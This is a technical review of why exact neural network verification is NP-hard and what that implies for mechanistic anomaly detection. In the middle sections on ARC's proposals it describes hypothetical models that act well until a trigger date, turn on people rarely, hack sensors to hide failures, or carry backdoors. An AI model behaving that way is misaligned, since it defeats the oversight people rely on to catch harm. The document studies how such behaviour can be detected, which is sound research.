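# Computational hardness of neural network verification and the limits of provable anomaly detection

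## What verification and mechanistic anomaly detection ask

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about everything a neural network can do. For example, it might try to prove that no small change to a photograph of a traffic sign alters the label an image classifier gives it, or that a loan model returns the same decision whatever the applicant's gender. Mechanistic anomaly detection is newer and much less settled. It aims to detect when a network produces an output that looks fine but reached it, on that particular input, in an unusual way. Exact verification is known to be intractable in general, even for simple networks. It is less clear whether the same difficulty limits detectors of unusual reasoning, and addressing that question requires some vocabulary from both fields.

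### Networks, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed function, the activation. A neuron is one such sum with its activation. In a ReLU network the activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; the final layer often goes without it. Two neurons are enough for an example:

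N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is the larger input, the first neuron passes on the difference and the second outputs zero. If x₂ is larger, the roles swap. Either way, the result is the distance |x₁ − x₂|, which is linear on each side of the line x₁ = x₂ and has a fold along it. Large ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but with far more folds. Each neuron is either on (it passes its sum through) or off (it outputs zero), and the whole network is linear as long as no neuron switches. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

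Such a network is readable when its weights are picked by hand, but usually not when they are learned in training. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two small networks with the same shape. One computes the larger of two numbers, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The other has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03, and Bollig says only that its function is less clear.

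Verifying a network means deciding whether its outputs have a given property for every input in a given set. For example, if both inputs of the two-neuron network range from 0 to 1, the property "the output never exceeds 1" holds, but "the output never exceeds 0.98" fails because the input (1, 0) gives 1. An input in the set that breaks the property is a witness (much of the literature says counterexample), and a network that has one is unsafe with respect to that property.

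*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Somebody has to be able to write the conditions as formulas. Bollig points out that nobody can do this for "the picture shows a dog", and that the network would probably be unnecessary if somebody could.

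A verifier may return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes the same conditions in terms of properties, where a sound algorithm accepts only true properties and a complete one accepts every true property. Either condition alone is trivial to meet, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "safe" is complete.

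The two-neuron network shows that a useful verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a program bounds each neuron separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum cannot exceed 2. This reasoning is valid, so the program is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove the true bound of 1 without using the fact that the two neurons are never on together. A complete method could split the square of inputs along the fold and treat each half exactly, but the number of cases may grow like 2ⁿ. Random testing can miss real violations. A thousand random points in the square have about a two-in-three chance of missing the two corners where the output exceeds 0.98, so a program that reported "safe" on that basis would be unsound.

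Programs of all these kinds entered the 2026 contest. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, returns "unknown" when its search finds no violation and its bounds are too loose for a proof. The tool nnenum is complete for ReLU networks. SobolBox searches for violations using well-spread sample points and optimisation. Its developer describes its reports that a property holds as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

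Even a verifier's soundness depends on the model of arithmetic it assumes. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes constructions that exploit differences between a full-precision network and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. The complexity results ignore rounding and treat weights as exact fractions.

### Why "unsafe" has a short proof and "safe" may not

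Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard yardstick for hard problems. A formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and SAT asks whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

Setting both variables to true satisfies every bracket, and anybody can check that quickly. If we add a fourth bracket, (not a or not b), no assignment works. No single assignment can prove this, so the direct way to prove it is to rule out all four. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ assignments to rule out.

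P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution is in P. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs. Deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment is in coNP, because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

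A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete; "complete" has a different meaning in "complete verifier". Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the hardness claims about verification include the condition "unless P = NP".

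Verification, like SAT, is asymmetric. A single violating input proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Inputs are real numbers, which could in principle need infinitely many digits, but this is not a problem for ReLU networks. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, only a system of linear inequalities remains, and any such system that has a solution has one in reasonably short fractions. Deciding whether a violating input exists is therefore in NP, and Bollig shows by a reduction from SAT that it is also NP-hard. The opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

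The contest rules reflect this difference. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree about an instance, the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation, which must supply an input they can run. A "safe" verdict has no equally simple check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes verifiers that output a proof certificate with the verdict, so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Such certificates guard against bugs in the verifier, but they are not guaranteed to be short. If every safe network had a short certificate that could be checked quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

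All of this concerns the worst case, so the claims cover every instance. Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on all networks and all properties. An algorithm could still be fast on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution, which would be an average-case result. For SAT, the gap between worst-case and typical difficulty is wide in practice. Modern solvers can solve many very large formulas, although no known algorithm solves all formulas efficiently.

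Which kind of result matters depends on where the instances come from. An average-case result may be enough for networks with random weights, but a guarantee about typical weights need not cover trained ones. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, observed in 2026 that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

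### The diamond, the vault and the cameras

In 2022, Paul Christiano set out mechanistic anomaly detection in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report its latent knowledge about the world when sensors could be misleading.

His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A machine-learning model predicts, very accurately, what the cameras will show over the next hour. On one input, it predicts an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. On another, it predicts the same pictures because somebody will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. If the two predictions match pixel for pixel, no test of the output can tell them apart, so any difference has to lie in how the model arrived at them.

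Christiano's proposal starts with training cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The next step is to look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, of why the model so often predicts this specific pattern of pixels. For example, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same from frame to frame. For a new input, the test is whether that explanation still covers the prediction. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect-looking copy between two frames. The image still stays the same, but the explanation no longer covers the prediction because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

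More generally, a real-valued function f combines the model with some check on its output, such as whether the diamond in the vault appears safe. Given a training set D, on which f varies around its mean E[f], and a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that account for the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual data points. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on mechanistic anomaly detection at ARC, gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average. A mechanistic detector would apply the same idea to the model's reasoning. If a model that has learned to add is given two numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them by its usual procedure, nothing anomalous has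 happened. But an input that looks ordinary is a mechanistic anomaly if the model handles it in a new way.

Xu also sketched how a detector might work, using a camera and a scale as sensors. In training, each reports a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one together a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because a real diamond triggers both. Any explanation that accounts for, say, 99.9% of this behaviour must include the diamond as a common cause. It can omit the case in which unrelated faults trigger both sensors at once, since that almost never happened in training. The detector raises an alarm if the joint signal on a new input depends on that case and an explanation without it still covers the training data.

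Such a detector might raise far too many false alarms. Filan objected that a useful AI system sometimes has to do something unprecedented, and that its reasoning would then be new for good reasons. ARC acknowledged this problem in its original proposal. If training included no robbery attempts, a clever new defence of the diamond could look as abnormal as tampering. Xu responds by narrowing the test to whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, regardless of why it is in the vault.

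Whether that distinction holds depends on what counts as an explanation or a mechanism, and neither term has an agreed formal definition, as Christiano said in 2022. The ARC researcher writing in 2026 reports that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly deprioritised it.

Theorems about difficulty therefore have to concern precisely defined substitutes for the problem. Christiano suggested backdoor detection as one substitute. Someone trains a network to behave normally on clean data and to output large numbers on a secret set of inputs. Given one input, the detector has to recognise whether the backdoor is responsible for a large output. He expected this to be far easier than deciding, without a suspicious input, whether a network contains a backdoor at all.

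### Why a good detection rate is not enough

A measured success rate is usually enough for faulty widgets, but the failures that worry Xu and Christiano are harder to measure. Xu considers a model that turns on people once in a billion inputs. A million test runs would have about a one in a thousand chance of showing a failure, while a billion runs in deployment would have about a 63% chance. Xu and Filan also discuss a model that checks the date and behaves well until day 50, so tests up to day 40 would find nothing wrong. Worse, a model might hack every sensor that could reveal the damage, so that its failures are never recorded.

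An explanation could help where testing cannot. Any explanation of why the date-checking model behaved well has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and a detector could raise the alarm then, before anyone knows what the model will do next.

Xu thinks part of the guarantee is easy to get as long as new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. If the detector flags every mechanism absent from a clean set of a million examples, the false alarm rate should be roughly one in a million. This bound does not establish that every dangerous input uses a mechanism the detector will flag as new, and it no longer holds if the input distribution changes.

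ARC has therefore aimed for methods that work in the worst case, which is a demanding goal. ARC acknowledges in an overview of its research that its approach would then need every possible behaviour of a network to have an explanation.

Verification is the obvious precedent for a guarantee of this strength, and it is NP-hard. Detection differs from it in two ways. A verifier must decide whether a property holds for all inputs, whereas a detector can compare one input at a time with a clean training set, which should make its task easier. But a verifier starts with a property written as a formula, and nobody has yet expressed "for the normal reason" as one. These differences leave open whether the hardness of verification limits what a provable detector can do.

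## Why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard

Whether the hardness of verification carries over to anomaly detection depends on where that hardness comes from, so this section gives the proof in full. The proof concerns a simplified problem with a ReLU network that has a single output g(x), a box of allowed inputs (for example, all points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1) and a threshold τ. The network is unsafe if g(x) > τ for some input in the box, and safe otherwise. All weights and limits are exact fractions.

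Deciding whether such a network is unsafe is NP-complete. Proving this requires showing that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard.

### Every unsafe network has a short proof

A violating input proves that a network is unsafe, but membership in NP also requires the proof to be short, and a violating input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021) avoid this problem in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* by guessing which neurons are on instead of the input.

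Take a neuron with weighted sum z and output y. The equation y = max(0, z) is not linear, but it splits into two cases that are:

- on: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

Choosing one case for every neuron gives a set of linear constraints, to which we add the definition of each weighted sum and the limits of the box. Every neuron has its own variables, so this works for any number of layers, and the full list of constraints is about as long as the description of the network. Maximising the output subject to these constraints is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the maximum exceeds τ, the chosen on-off pattern proves that the network is unsafe. Conversely, if the network is unsafe, some input produces an output above τ, so the linear program for that input's on-off pattern has a maximum above τ.

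The two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows how this works. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1 and set τ = 0.98. If we guess that the first neuron is on and the second is off, the linear program maximises x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ x₂. The maximum is 1, at the input (1, 0), so the network is unsafe. Guessing that both neurons are on would not have revealed this, because the constraints then force x₁ = x₂ and the output is 0. With τ = 1 the network is safe, but to prove it we have to solve the linear program for all four on/off patterns.

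The same argument shows that every unsafe network has a violating input with few enough digits to serve as the proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022) give this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, using the fact that solvable linear programs have short solutions.

### Why trying every pattern takes too long

A deterministic algorithm cannot guess the pattern, but it can solve the linear program for each pattern in turn. A network of n neurons can have all 2ⁿ patterns. This happens, for example, when there are n inputs between 0 and 1 and each input xᵢ feeds its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2), because each neuron is then on or off regardless of the others.

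In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the same growth when networks are encoded in a straightforward way for general-purpose solvers, which may end up splitting the problem into 2ⁿ subproblems. They report that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Their test case was 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has only 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off.

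If a network has few inputs, many on-off combinations of its neurons are impossible. A neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) cites a classical result that m such boundaries in d dimensions create at most on the order of mᵈ regions. For example, 32 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 5,489 regions, so a layer of 32 neurons with three inputs can produce at most 5,489 of its roughly 4.3 billion on-off combinations. For a single layer, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially only if the number of inputs grows too.

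But a huge number of patterns does not prove that verification is hard. If we add up the n neurons ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2), the network has 2ⁿ patterns, but we can see without checking them all that its maximum is n/2, reached when every input is 1. The second half of the proof shows that an algorithm that could find a shortcut like this for every network would also solve SAT.

### Turning a formula into a network

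The proof uses 3-SAT, a version of SAT that is still NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clause (X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) is false only if X₁ and X₃ are false and X₂ is true.

We need a fast way to convert any 3-SAT formula into a network and a threshold, so that the network is unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Anyone with a fast verifier could then decide 3-SAT quickly by building the network and running the verifier on it.

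A natural encoding gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. However, the box also contains inputs like 0.5, which do not correspond to any assignment. If one of these could push the output over the threshold, the network might be unsafe even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a recipe that handles this neatly with four ReLUs per clause. Write ℓ for the value of a literal, which is xᵢ for the variable Xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Each clause gets:

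- three literal units, one per literal, each computing ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), with output weight 2/3
- one overflow unit, computing ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1

The network's output g is the sum of these weighted terms over all clauses.

Suppose first that every input is 0 or 1. A true literal has ℓ = 1, so its unit outputs 1/2 and adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to the total. A false literal adds nothing. The overflow unit then removes the surplus if more than one literal is true:

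| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The overflow unit makes every satisfied clause add the same amount to the output, so an assignment that leaves u of the m clauses false gives an output of (m − u)/3. Without this unit, a clause with three true literals would add three times as much as a clause with one, which could offset two false clauses elsewhere.

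### Why fractional inputs do not help

Soltanalian proves that this formula also describes the maximum over the whole box:

max g = (m − u)/3

where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. To see why, take any input in the box and round each coordinate, to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. It is enough to show that rounding never lowers the output, and we can check this one clause at a time.

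If the clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had values of at most 1/2 before rounding, so all three literal units output zero. The overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding, and it contributes exactly 0 afterwards.

Now suppose the clause is true after rounding, so that it contributes 1/3. We have to show that it did not contribute more than this before. Let p be the number of its literals with values above 1/2, and let S be the sum of those p values. The literal units add

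2/3 × (S − p/2) = 2S/3 − p/3.

The average of all three literals is at least S/3, so the overflow unit subtracts at least S/3 − 1/3. The contribution is therefore at most

2S/3 − p/3 − S/3 + 1/3 = 1/3 − (p − S)/3.

No literal has a value above 1, so S is at most p and the contribution is at most 1/3. Summed over the clauses, the rounded input does at least as well as the original.

Soltanalian derives the same inequality differently, by adding up how far the inputs lie from 0 or 1 across the whole formula. The report also includes a numerical check on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. Soltanalian counted the false clauses by trying every assignment, then used a separate optimiser to maximise the corresponding networks. The two results agreed to within about 10⁻¹⁴. Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proofs and draft the text, which is a reason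 to want an independent check like the one the clause-by-clause argument provides for this step.

We set the threshold to τ = m/3 − 1/6. If the formula is satisfiable, some input produces an output of m/3, which is above τ, so the network is unsafe. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/3, which is below τ, and the network is safe. A formula with 1,000 clauses becomes a network with 4,000 ReLUs in a single hidden layer, which a computer can construct almost immediately. A sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

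### An example with eight clauses

A clause on three variables can negate them in eight ways, from (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) to (not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃). The formula containing all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one clause false, the one whose literals are all false. For instance, setting every variable to false falsifies (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and satisfies the other seven. So u = 1, and the maximum of the formula's 32-ReLU network should be (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3.

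We can check this at the input (0, 0, 0), where the true literals are the negated ones. Three clauses have one true literal, three have two, and one has three, for a total of 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. The literal units therefore add 12 × 1/3 = 4. The overflow units subtract 1/3 for each of the three clauses with two true literals and 2/3 for the clause with three, a total of 5/3. The output is 4 − 5/3 = 7/3.

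Fractional inputs give lower outputs here. Moving the first input from 0 to 0.2 reduces the output from about 2.33 to 1.8. At the centre of the box, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), every literal unit outputs zero and every overflow unit subtracts 1/6, so the output is −4/3.

For comparison, Soltanalian builds a satisfiable formula of the same size by replacing (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) with a second copy of a clause that holds when all the variables are false. Setting every variable to false now satisfies all eight clauses, and the maximum rises to 8/3. With the threshold at 8/3 − 1/6 = 5/2, the first network is safe and the second is unsafe.

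The networks have the same number of neurons and the same kinds of weights, and their maxima differ by only 1/3. A verifier can find the difference by trying all eight assignments when there are three variables, but trying all 2^100 assignments is infeasible when there are 100. A verifier that is always fast would need another way to tell whether any assignment satisfies every clause.

### A second route, through graphs

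Soltanalian mentions another way to show hardness using the two-neuron network, which computes |x₁ − x₂|. This is 1 if one input is 0 and the other is 1, and 0 if they are equal. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. To turn a graph into a larger network, we assign each point an input between 0 and 1, use one copy of the two-neuron network for each edge, and add the copies' outputs. If all inputs are 0 or 1, they divide the points into two groups, and the total is the number of edges between the groups.

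Allowing fractional inputs does not raise the network's maximum output. If we hold all the inputs but one fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input, so its largest value is at one end of the range. We can therefore move each input in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. The network's maximum output is the largest number of edges that any division of the points into two groups can cut, and finding that number is the NP-hard problem max-cut. For a triangle, the network has six ReLUs and its maximum output is 2, because at least two of the three points always end up in the same group.

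Both constructions use a network with one hidden layer of simple neurons. Verification is hard because the neurons share inputs. Setting an input to 1 may help satisfy one clause but make another harder to satisfy, so a verifier has to find the best compromise across all the clauses.

### Flaws in the first proof and their repair

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete and gave a proof in an appendix. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof.

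To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues offered a violating input as the short proof, which anyone can check by running the network. They did not show that a violating input with a reasonable number of digits exists. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by guessing the on-off pattern of the ReLUs.

The problem with the hardness proof was more serious, because the construction does not work as written. It also starts from 3-SAT. For each clause, a small piece of the network computes

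1 − ReLU(1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these values up, and the formula is satisfiable if the sum can equal the number of clauses. This is correct if the inputs are 0 or 1. To keep them close to those values, Katz and colleagues added a further piece for each input,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would meet this condition. In fact, every input between 0 and 1 meets it. At x = 1/2, for example, both terms are zero, and zero is in the permitted range.

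The construction would classify the eight-clause formula as satisfiable, although it is unsatisfiable. At the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause counts as true and the clause values sum to 8. Soltanalian's network outputs −4/3 at the same point.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty piece with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero makes the reduction correct. They note that Katz and colleagues fixed this part in a different way in an extended version of their paper in 2021, but that the gap in the membership argument remained. They also found a mistake in a second published hardness proof, by Ruan and colleagues, which treated all negative numbers as "false" although different negative numbers behave differently in a sum.

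In the same paper, Sälzer and Lange went further and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLUs and computes

(sum over inputs of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃))).

The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum, which is subtracted from the first, is never negative, and at such an input it equals the number of false clauses. The output can therefore equal n/2 only if the formula is satisfiable. This shows that verification is hard even for shallow networks.

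Soltanalian's network is equally shallow, but unlike in the 2021 network, the maximum of its output gives the exact number of clauses that can be satisfied. If we write the eight-clause formula twice, every assignment falsifies two of the sixteen clauses. The 2021 network then outputs 3/2 − 2 = −1/2 at every input of zeros and ones, but 0 at the centre of the box, so its maximum no longer shows how many clauses are false. The 2021 proof still holds because 0 is below the target of 3/2. Soltanalian needs the exact count to prove the stronger result that hardness survives small random noise in the weights.

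### Some safe networks probably have no short proof

The reduction also limits how short a proof of safety can be, however long anyone searches for one. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines a query for whether a counterexample exists, and a network is safe exactly when that query is unsatisfiable.

For a single on-off pattern, such a proof is always short. In the two-neuron network with the first neuron on and the second off, the output is x₁ − x₂. Adding the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, so the output cannot exceed 1. Linear programming theory guarantees that for any pattern that contains no violation, some weighted sum of the constraints proves it. But a proof that treats each pattern separately may need 2ⁿ of these sums.

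Sometimes a much shorter proof covers all the patterns together. The sum of n neurons ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) has 2ⁿ patterns, but n bounds, showing that each neuron outputs at most 1/2, prove that the sum never exceeds n/2. A short proof like this for every safe network would be useful, even if it were hard to find.

If every safe network had a short proof of safety that a program could check in polynomial time, every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Soltanalian's reduction converts any such formula into a safe network, so anyone could confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable by rebuilding the network and checking its proof of safety. Deciding whether a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

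If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then for any fixed format of quickly checkable proofs and any polynomial limit on their length, some safe networks have no proof of safety within the limit. Faster hardware or a better search method cannot change this, because the short proofs do not exist. Switching to a different format may change which networks lack short proofs, but there will still be some.

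This conclusion assumes that NP differs from coNP. The conclusion about search time assumes only that P differs from NP, which is a weaker assumption. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. As far as anyone knows, P and NP could differ while every safe network still had a short proof. Verification would then be slow in the worst case only because proofs were hard to find, and a developer who had one could give it to others to check quickly.

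## Restrictions and tolerances that leave verification hard, and those that make it easy

The reduction from 3-SAT gives every variable its own input and every clause its own neurons, and it relies on exact weights and an exact threshold. In practice, a controller may have only a few sensors, its users may accept an approximate answer, and trained weights are not neat fractions. Most of these differences do not make verification easier in the worst case, but a few restrictions do make it fast.

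The simplest restriction, checking a smaller set of inputs, is not enough to make verification easy. A robustness check, for example, covers only a small neighbourhood of one photograph, but Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that for networks with one hidden layer and one output, verification is coNP-hard on every input set that contains a ball, however small. A scaling argument makes this plausible. In a network without constant terms, halving the input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Deciding whether it is positive anywhere is NP-hard, and adding constants can move the origin to any point. The violations near that point are tiny, however, so the argument does not settle whether large violations are easier to find.

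### Few inputs

Having few inputs limits the number of linear regions in deeper networks too. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(hd) regions, so solving a linear program on each takes polynomial time when d and h are fixed.

The number of regions can still grow quickly with the number of inputs and layers. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, two inputs give about a million regions and ten inputs give about 10³⁰. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues tested have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below the number of on-off combinations, but still far too large to make checking every region practical.

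A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial in the size of the instance, where f depends only on d but may grow very fast. Froese and colleagues found such an algorithm for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. This happens exactly when, in some region, the weights of the active neurons fail to span all d directions. To search for such a region, the algorithm finds at most d + 1 neurons at each step, at least one of which must be active there, and tries each in turn. Every choice adds a new direction, so the search is at most d steps deep and has at most (d + 1)ᵈ branches. With five inputs, that is at most 7,776 branches, regardless of the number of neurons.

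Verification probably has no algorithm of this kind. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved this for the question of whether a network's output is ever positive. The proof starts from the problem of choosing one point of each colour from a graph with k colours so that every two chosen points are joined. Trying all the choices takes about nᵏ steps for a graph with n points. The reduction turns the graph into a network with one hidden layer whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Keeping the number of inputs this small was difficult because in the usual reductions it grows with the size of the whole instance.

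The lower bound on running time uses the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for the colour problem has a worst-case running time whose exponent is at least proportional to k, so any verifier has one at least proportional to d. Going through the regions is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case. Each additional hidden layer makes the problem harder, moving it up a level in the W-hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable.

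The theorem shows that having few dimensions would not be enough for a fast verifier. Verifying image networks could therefore remain slow even if, as people often assume, natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Even a single input is not enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep, because the exponent hd then grows with the depth.

### Narrow networks

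A deep network can compute a complicated function even if its width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, is very small. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 30 times in a row takes only two neurons per layer but produces a function with about a billion linear pieces.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1. Verification here means deciding whether some input makes the output exactly zero.

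With only one input, a whole truth assignment has to fit into one number. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. With the digits 1 and 3, a valid number lies either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, and the gap leaves room for a ramp:

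- lead(x) = 1 if x ≤ 1/2
- lead(x) = 8x − 3 if x is between 1/2 and 3/4
- lead(x) = 3 if x ≥ 3/4

The network can now move the first digit to the end by computing 4x − lead(x) and adding the digit back in the last place. In the example, 7/16 becomes 13/16, and a second rotation gives 7/16 again.

A second number, the flag, records whether the clauses are true. At the start of each clause, the network divides the flag by 4 and adds 3/4. As the digits rotate past, it subtracts the 3/4 at the clause's first true literal. After the last clause, the flag is zero if and only if every clause was true. Storing the input and the flag takes two neurons per layer, and a third is enough for the intermediate calculations.

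This shows that width 3 is enough for NP-completeness if only valid encodings count as inputs. But a verifier also has to consider inputs like 0.6, which encode no assignment. To rule these out, Bournez and colleagues use the function

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x ≥ 3/4
- F(x) = 1 otherwise

F removes a valid first digit and sends everything else to 1, where further applications leave it. After n applications, the result is zero only at the 2ⁿ valid encodings, which for n = 2 are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. The ramps create false zeros, but all of these lie extremely close to shorter encodings, and another part of the network fills in the missing digits. A fourth neuron carries the result of this test to the final layer, which adds it to the number of false clauses. The output is therefore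 zero at some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not.

The proof needs extreme precision because later layers can greatly magnify a small error. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the ramps have a width of 4^(−2462), or about 10^(−1482). Writing this number down takes about 4,900 bits. The number of bits still grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, so the theorem holds, but deployed networks do not have weights with this many bits. If the single input were an ordinary 32-bit number, a computer could try all of its roughly four billion values. The theorem shows that narrowness alone does not make exact verification easy, but it has little bearing on narrow networks that use ordinary computer arithmetic.

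Verification is easy at width 1. Each layer computes ReLU(ah + b) from the previous value h, so the network's output either never decreases or never increases as the input grows. The output has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces for L layers, and an algorithm can list them. The complexity at width 2 is open, although Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard. Width 3 is also open when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

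### Running a network repeatedly

A neural controller runs many times, and each output affects the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple version in which a width-4 network has four inputs and four outputs, and each output becomes the next input. They ask whether some starting point in a given box reaches a target region within T steps. The complexity depends on how the instance states T:

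- If we write T in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If we write T in binary, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, so proofs may be exponentially long.
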